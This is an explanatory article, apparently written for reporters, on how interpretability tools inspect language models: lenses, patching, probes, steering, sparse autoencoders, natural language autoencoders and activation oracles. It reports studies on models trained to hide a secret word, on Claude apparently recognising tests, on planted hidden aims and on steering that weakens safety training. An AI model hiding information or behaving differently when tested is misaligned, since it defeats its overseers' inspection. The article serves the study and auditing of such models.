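A word can also appear in the lens's output without affecting how the model does the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" component of its activations with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both tasks, but only the first depended on the component the lens found.

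The opposite error is to assume that information is missing because no word for it appears. In another experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines all had roughly the same width, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have kept track of the line length, yet the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines, so the information that controlled the line breaks was somewhere the lens could not read.

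The same could happen with a political bias or a habit of evasion. If a model has learned to avoid a subject so thoroughly that it does so automatically, words such as "censored" or "forbidden" may never appear, so their absence is not evidence that the model discusses the subject freely.

### Activation patching

Replacing an activation, as Anthropic did with Texas and California, tests more directly whether it matters. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run of the model. Lincroft and colleagues explain the method with two prompts that differ in one detail. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

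1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the target prompt unchanged and record its answer.
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and position replace the activation with the saved one. Then let the remaining layers continue as usual.

In their demonstration, the saved activation came from layer 20 at the word "Tower". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for this activation. After they copied the activation into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model answered "Paris".

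The changed answer shows that this activation was enough to turn "Rome" into "Paris" in this context, but not that it contained the word "Paris". The patch copied every number in the list, including whatever represented the tower, France or famous landmarks, and later layers may have derived the city from any of these. The swap of "spider" for "ant" was more selective because it changed only two components.

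Some successful patches are also trivial. Replacing the activations for the landmark's name before the first layer has the same effect as typing a different name. Copying the final layer's activation at the end of the prompt copies the finished prediction. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at many layers and positions, with many pairs of prompts, to see where the information that determines the prediction is at each stage.

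An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues take it to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. It might be at another position, since attention may have copied "Colosseum" to the end of the prompt before the patched layer. It might also be in several places, so that if one copy were replaced, the others would still produce "Rome". Or the patch might have had an effect too small to change the top word. If the probability of "Paris" rose from 1% to 30% while "Rome" stayed ahead, someone looking only at the answer would record a failure, so the probabilities from all three runs are worth saving.

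## What do probes and steering show?

Someone interested in a particular concept, such as whether a text is hostile, can look for a direction in the model's activations associated with it. This differs from using a lens, which can only show words from the model's vocabulary, and from the patch in the Colosseum example, which replaced a whole activation. A probe measures activations along the direction. Steering and ablation change activations along it while the model runs, to test whether the output also changes.

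### How a linear probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher might collect restaurant reviews and label each one positive or negative. The researcher runs every review through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one position, usually the last token. Software then finds a set of weights, one for each number in the activation, that gives positive reviews high scores and negative reviews low ones. These weights belong to the probe, and the model's own weights stay the same. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the score of a text is:

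score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here h is the activation and w is the probe's list of weights, which defines a direction. This is the same multiply-and-add measurement as in the king and queen example. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as positive.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and the first mostly reflects a review's length. A short positive review is at (−1, 2) and a long one is at (9, 2), while a short negative review is at (−4, 1) and a long one is at (6, 1). A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the second number, so it gives both positive reviews a score of 2 and both negative reviews a score of 1. A threshold of 1.5 then sorts all four correctly.

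Probes can work well on real models too. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B to detect positive Yelp reviews and true answers to questions. Given two random new texts, one with the property they were built to detect and one without it, the best probes scored the first higher 96% to 98% of the time.

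### Why perfect accuracy can mean nothing

Sadeghi and Becker had at least a thousand new texts for each test. A reporter may have only 50 prompts in total, and a probe can sort 50 prompts perfectly even if the labels are nonsense.

The reason is a matter of counting. A probe for activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights and usually an offset, b, so it has 4,097 numbers to adjust. Requiring a score of +1 for every prompt in one group and −1 for every prompt in the other gives 50 equations:

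w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 50

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. With 50 equations and 4,097 unknowns, there is almost always a solution, whatever the labels are. The exceptions are cases such as two prompts with identical activations but different labels, because a probe must give both the same score. There are more than a quadrillion ways to label 50 prompts, and for each one there is normally a probe that classifies all 50 correctly.

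In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any three points, however they are labelled, unless all three lie on one line. Three is the limit because no straight line can separate the two groups when four points form a square and opposite corners share a label. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit rises to 4,097 points. Using somewhat more prompts than that does not help much, because with 8,194 prompts half of all possible labellings would still be separable.

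*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrated the problem in a study of political censorship in nine models. Probes trained to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched prompts on other subjects reached 100% accuracy at every layer tested. But on Qwen3-8B, probes for telling food from technology also reached 100%, as did probes for geography and music. Frank then shuffled the labels on the political prompts 200 times, which made them meaningless. From the third layer onwards, probes trained on the shuffled labels still reached 100% accuracy on their training prompts.

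The shuffled labels are a null control, the same analysis run where no real effect can exist. The food and technology prompts do differ in subject, so there is a real difference to find, and they show that a perfect score is not unique to politics.

### Testing on categories the probe has not seen

Accuracy on prompts not used in training is the informative measure. When Frank held back a sixth of the prompts at a time, probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models.

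Holding back a whole category is better still, because a probe trained on several prompts about Tiananmen Square may recognise another one by its topic alone. Frank therefore trained on five of six sensitive topics and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 100%, depending on the model.

These figures are encouraging but a little inflated. Each test used only two to eight prompts, and random guessing would get two prompts right one time in four. Frank also picked the best layer after seeing the results. The figure for one model, GLM-4, was 78.8% when averaged over a range of layers fixed beforehand. Since all the sensitive topics involved China, a probe could have done well by detecting Chinese subjects in general. Adding prompts about topics such as Chinese cooking or rivers would help rule that out.

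The worry about what probes learn predates today's chatbots. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identified nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probes to predict that instead. Only memorising words could help with this "control task". As Barez and colleagues explain, subtracting accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one gives a measure called selectivity:

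selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe therefore provided much weaker evidence about ELMo, which is one reason to prefer simple linear probes.

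Another useful comparison is between a probe and a classifier that uses no activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Linear probes averaged 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that only counted the words in each text reached 0.914. A probe that barely beats word counts may have found little in the model that wasn't obvious from the text.

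### How steering works

A probe doesn't change the model's computation, so even a very accurate one can't show that the output depends on what it detects. Steering tests for that dependence by adding a direction to the model's activations during a run.

The usual method starts with two contrasting sets of prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used 50 pairs for each of five traits, including politeness and formality. For formality, the researcher records the activations for the formal and the casual prompts at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

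v = average of h over the formal prompts − average of h over the casual prompts

The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model later answers some other prompt, the software adds a multiple of it to the activation at the same layer, and the remaining layers continue as usual:

h′ = h + α · v

The multiplier α sets the strength of the steering. At 0 nothing changes, positive values push towards formal language, and negative values push towards casual language. Asked to turn down a party invitation, a model steered with a positive α might write "I regret that I am unable to attend" instead of "Sorry, can't make it."

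The toy reviews show why a good probe may be a poor steering vector. The positive reviews average (4, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 1). Adding this difference moves the short negative review from (−4, 1) to (−1, 2), the position of the short positive review, and moves the long negative review to the position of the long positive one. Adding the probe's weights, (0, 1), moves the short negative review to (−4, 2). The probe would now classify it as positive, but it matches neither positive review, and later layers may process it differently. The mean difference makes a bad probe because it also depends on length. It gives the long negative review a score of 19 and the short positive review −1.

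Sadeghi and Becker found the same kind of split in their three models. They compared directions at steering strengths that caused equal disturbance to the models' predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the answers. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The mean difference was a worse detector than the best probe for both concepts, ranking 60% to 89% of pairs correctly. If steering with a probe's weights has no effect, the concept may still affect the model's output, and the mean difference is worth trying.

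### Ablation as the reverse test

Ablation removes a direction. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the formula is:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The part in brackets measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and the subtraction removes that amount. For example, with v̂ = (0, 1), ablation turns (9, 2) into (9, 0). If a model normally writes formal letters and removing the formality direction makes them casual, the formality probably depended on something along that direction.

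Removing a direction can do more than erase the information it carries. In the toy model, the second number is 2 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones, so setting it to 0 makes every review look more negative than any real one. Replacing it with the average, 1.5, would be a fairer test. Some studies also multiply the subtracted part by more than 1, which reverses the sign of the activation's value along that direction. Frank used multipliers of 2 or more on Qwen3-8B, so those experiments are closer to steering in the opposite direction than to simple removal.

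As with patching, if ablation doesn't change the answer, the model may just hold the same information elsewhere. If the answer does change, the cause may be general damage to the model. Frank therefore also removed sentiment, formality and random directions to see whether doing so had the same effect.

### What a successful steer proves

Suppose a reporter builds a direction from candid and evasive answers and uses it to steer a model that avoids discussing the 1989 killings, and the model then describes them. This shows that changing the activations this way can change the answer. It also suggests that the weights hold the facts, provided the answers used to build the direction were about something else. If those answers mentioned the killings, the subject may have come from the steering vector.

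The result does not show that the model normally uses this direction to produce its answers, because many different vectors can have the same effect. For instance, if the second number of an activation has no effect on the later layers, adding (3, 1) has the same result as adding (3, 50), and we can't tell from the behaviour which one is "the" direction for candour. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large models have many such directions with no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, adding random directions at right angles to a steering vector made almost no difference to its effect. Vectors that they extracted by two different methods also had similar effects, although some pointed in very different directions.

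Their experiments are weaker than the argument. The random additions had length 1, so they would barely change a much longer steering vector. Two vectors that both do very little will also have similar effects. The basic point still holds, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also supports it. It found that random directions, and even single numbers in the activation, rarely worked for steering at a fixed strength. When the strength varied with the context, they steered about as well on several tasks as directions learned for the purpose.

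Successful steering also doesn't show that a developer put the direction there. Any large body of human writing will include candid and evasive answers, so a model trained on it may well represent the difference without any special training. Comparing the model with its base version could show what later training changed, but not why.

It is also common for a probe to read a property that has little or no effect on the model's output. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) drew on a finding from behavioural economics that people who have lost money tend to take more risks while the loss exists only on paper, and fewer once they have settled it. They used 756 pairs of prompts to find a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished paper gains and losses from settled ones, and it also distinguished them in new prompts. Then they steered along this direction while the model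 chose how much to bet, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "paper", but if the direction controlled betting, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects.

Without that test, the researchers could easily have misread the data. Prompts further along the direction went with larger bets, by about 84 francs for a typical difference between prompts. After the researchers accounted for factors such as the prompt's subject and the amount of money involved, the difference in bets shrank to about 5 francs, which chance could explain.

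In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Altering the features that most closely matched the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour 6.1% of the time. The rate was 17.6% when they also used the features' behaviour in actual runs to choose which ones to alter. So the features that best matched the probe were not the ones that most influenced the model's behaviour.

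### Random directions as a control

Steering needs its own null control, such as a random direction or one built from scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered story events in OLMo, an open model, towards and away from the category "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. At the highest strength, the chosen direction raised the share by 34 points or lowered it by 25, compared with the random direction.

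That study used a single random direction, and others might have had larger or smaller effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) made a similar comparison for the correctness of answers in Qwen2-7B. Steering along the learned direction changed the result by 9.1 points between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings. Neither a random direction nor one at right angles to the learned direction had a statistically significant effect.

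Some answers also change more easily than others. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again, steering turned an extra 18% to 44% into "I don't know", depending on the model. Among wrong answers that it nearly always repeated, the figure was 2% to 5%. Steering in random directions also changed the unstable answers more than the stable ones, though by much less. It therefore helps to ask a question several times before steering, because a change under steering is weaker evidence if the model already gives different answers.

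### How reliable steering is

Average results can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. A demonstration with one or two well-chosen prompts can therefore mislead, even unintentionally.

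Some of these failures can be anticipated from the pairs of contrasting examples used to build the steering vector, which is the average of the differences within each pair. Steering worked better and backfired less often when these differences pointed roughly the same way. When they were scattered, the average represented them poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is too simple a description of how the model represents a behaviour. Both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ for longer answers.

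Results also vary between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The three methods differ from the simple mean difference, but for any borrowed technique, success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

**Side effects.** Steering one behaviour usually changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) at Singapore Management University steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B and had another model rate the replies for 67 behaviours. Steering each behaviour significantly affected about 22 to 33 others. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other differently.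 In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Much of the pattern reflected whether replies became more elaborate or more terse. In the Tiananmen example, a vector meant to increase candour might simply make the model write more, and a fuller answer has more chances to mention the killings. It would help to derive a vector for fuller answers from neutral subjects, apply it to the Tiananmen question, and check whether the killings appear then too. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, sometimes even when the person doing it intended something harmless.

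**Comparison with plain prompting.** A person who wants a model to be more formal can also ask it to be. Wu and colleagues compared steering with instructions in the prompt, using concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the user's request and its fluency. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that got 0 on any of them, for example by ignoring the request, got 0 overall.

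| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but was nearly the worst at steering. With every steering method, greater strength made replies less relevant to the request, so increasing the strength was not a solution. The low scores for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect bad labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the features, which they acknowledge often miss broader meanings. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply that uses posts from Stack Exchange forums, argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

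More recent methods have narrowed the gap with prompting but not closed it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics and social bias, among other things. Some steering methods made the models express the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but all of those had more side effects overall.

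When steering works less well than prompting, that matters less to someone inspecting a model than to a developer. They want to learn whether an internal state affects the output, and an instruction in the prompt can't isolate that state. But prompting is still a useful comparison. If adding "please answer fully" to the prompt produces the same account of 1989 as a steering vector, the reporter has a simpler experiment that anyone can repeat.

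The language of the prompt also matters. Yang and colleagues built their steering vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, steering with the mean difference expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. The method's overall benefit dropped to 46% of the English figure, while prompting kept all of its benefit. Anyone who steers a model in both English and Chinese therefore needs an unsteered answer in each language for comparison.

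## Can a tool describe a model's internals in plain language?

Probes and steering vectors only help with a concept somebody has already thought of. A reporter who doesn't know what to look for would rather have a list of what an activation contains. Sparse autoencoders produce such a list, with a short label for each item. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a single activation in several short passages of English.

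### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on activations from one layer of a model. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each place in the list is a feature with its own direction. The rebuilt activation is essentially the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard formulas:

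h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in h)

Here x is the activation, h is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss measures the rebuilding error, and the second discourages the network from using many features at once. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used lists 64 times as long as the activation and kept 32 features. An activation of 4,096 numbers would then have 262,144 possible features, with 32 active at a time.

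The features have no names when training ends. To label one, software runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly and prompts another language model to describe what they have in common. A judge model then uses the label to predict which of some new passages activate the feature. The label's score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

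A feature's label can mislead because it is based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. If those passages all describe street protests, the feature gets the label "protests", but at lower strengths it might respond to any crowd, including one at a football match. A reporter who saw the feature active while a model described a public square might wrongly conclude that the model was representing a protest.

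What a neuron seems to represent can also depend on which texts researchers use. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google studied BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences that activated a neuron most. They found that a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another, which they called an "interpretability illusion". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), OpenAI researchers who automated the labelling of neurons in 2023 acknowledged a related weakness in their score, which could not distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it.

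Heap and colleagues tested whether a good score shows that the model has learned the concept. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, and on copies whose trained weights were replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings the labels for their features scored about as well as those for the trained models' features, particularly in the larger models. One possible reason is that a random network still carries information about the input words through its layers. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. If all the top examples for a feature contain the same word, the feature may show little more than that the word was in the text.

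A list of features also doesn't show how a model got from a question to an answer. Researchers try to show this for a single prompt with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. In the Dallas example, "Texas" contributes to "Austin". To make the graph, they replace the model's perceptron parts with a network that imitates their output using features that people can label. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the graph describes this replacement model, which could produce the same output in a different way from the original. The usual version also copies the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, and uses unlabelled "error" nodes for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The graph is therefore a hypothesis until somebody tests it on the original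 model, as Anthropic did by swapping Texas for California.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used ordinary English in place of the list of features. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. One round works like this:

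1. The software takes an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1.
2. It inserts the activation into the verbaliser's prompt, where a word's starting list of numbers would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing it.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, processes this description. A final fitted step converts its last state into a guess at the original activation.
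4. The software measures the squared distance between the guess and the original.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is the average of these distances:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is its description and R(z) is the reconstructor's guess at h. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it produces several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to the best guesses.

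The usual measure of success compares this loss with that of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation:

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − average activation‖²)

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.4 and the NLA's loss is 0.1, the share of variation captured is 0.75. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation. Each NLA also covers only one layer.

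### Why the loss does not require the truth

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, let alone true. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The descriptions are in fluent English because the researchers trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these guesses before starting the rounds described above, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

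They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

But a false sentence can also carry information. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA description named a source that the text did not mention, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Those are the annals of a Korean dynasty, so the name could still steer the reconstructor towards the right subject. Šekrst and Geld give an invented example about a model's reasoning, in which a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that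 the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstructor's guess.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although a judge model rated 99.3% of the second one's claims as implausible. During training, the first one's share of plausible claims also fell, from 21% to 7.6%.

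The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA, which started from only the closing paragraph of each guess, about the last word, explained 67% of the variance. A few accurate words may therefore account for most of the score. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and training removed it within 100 rounds. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it didn't help tell them apart. Training puts much less pressure on falsehoods that vary with the text, since these can help.

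### How often the descriptions are false

To measure how often the Opus 4.6 NLA makes false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against that text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

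The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This is a reason to read the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, though the same verbaliser produces all of them and could repeat its mistake. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

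Results for open-weight models, the ones a reporter can use, look worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different wrong names. When Lek, Xia and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, the problem grew as the reconstructions improved, whereas Anthropic had found a flat rate. Their measure is not identical to Anthropic's, and it would count a reasonable guess that goes beyond the text as unsupported.

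Yet the same descriptions contained a lot of correct information. A judge model given only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. So a description can be a good guide to what a passage is about even when most of its individual claims are unsupported.

One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to reward accuracy directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, a university notice about a Korean language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Limiting the reward to a short final phase of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness. But the judge could only check claims about the text, so it neither rewarded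 nor penalised claims about the model's inner state.

### Testing a description by editing it

Checking a claim about the model's reasoning takes an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried one on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break, before the second line had begun, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

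steering direction = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added this direction to the model's activation only at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is evidence that the description identified something that influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because a direction made from the word "mouse" might just make that word more likely. The researchers ran a second test in which the edited words were not the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and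 steered the model with the difference, it gave more odd numbers than when they steered it in a random direction.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but they don't accept that it must be a belief about rewards. The edit might work like a new instruction in the prompt. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

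### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's description may not mention the subject a reporter cares about, but an activation oracle answers a specific question, such as "Is the model hiding information?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts and predicting nearby words, all from activations. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

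The drawback is that the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports further problems with an oracle for Qwen3 32B. About half of its answers about the model's reasoning were vague. In one test, the researchers gave Qwen maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 neutral phrases from its working. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer even when the internal states behind the phrase were different, which suggests that it was responding to the words.

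The same researchers asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs. It always distinguished these subjects from ordinary ones. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it may already contain the censored facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the text of the conversation did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The researchers suspect that training the oracle had weakened Qwen's censorship.

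This confusion between two sources of knowledge affects other tools too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when it had only the original text, the same as a version trained to answer from activations. When the describing model knew facts that the model under study did not, it often supplied them. An NLA's verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could do the same. A simple control is to give an ordinary copy of the model the text and the same question. If it produces the same answer, the activations may have added nothing.

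### What a readable description is good for

Anyone can read an NLA description, and nobody has to choose in advance which concept to look for. This helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, and well before the reply switched to Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. It is hard to see what question to an activation oracle would have raised the same suspicion. A reporter could form it from the descriptions, but would rarely have the training data to confirm it.

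Descriptions can also reveal information that a small model doesn't report when asked. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3 8B guessed the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the essays. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the text alone, so for some questions a stronger model is the better tool. NLAs have also helped automated auditors find aims that researchers had planted in a model.

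The danger is that people readily believe fluent text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and calls the NLA a method that "does speak for itself". It also warns that the descriptions can be wrong, as when one included a quotation about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Anthropic reads descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld argue that the claim about turning thoughts into text spreads more widely than the warning. They worry that a regulator could treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence.

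They also point out that independent confirmation is hardest to get where people most want these tools. On a popular set of coding problems, NLA descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a test in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. This would happen if the descriptions reflect a suspicion of being tested, but also if the activations merely registered artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly to determine which explanation is right.

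A description may also leave out the cause of a behaviour, which is often what a reporter wants to know. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with SAE labels, NLA descriptions or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

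The researchers found the actual causes by editing prompts and running the model again. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation of this kind, with Claude Opus choosing the edits, cost about one to two dollars and did not involve looking at activations.

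## What can be used without writing code?

The probing and steering studies required programming, but several websites now offer some of the same methods through buttons and text boxes. The largest of them, Neuronpedia, hosts feature dictionaries, lenses and NLAs for dozens of open-weight models. The others cover fewer models or methods, and some restrict who can use them.

### Neuronpedia

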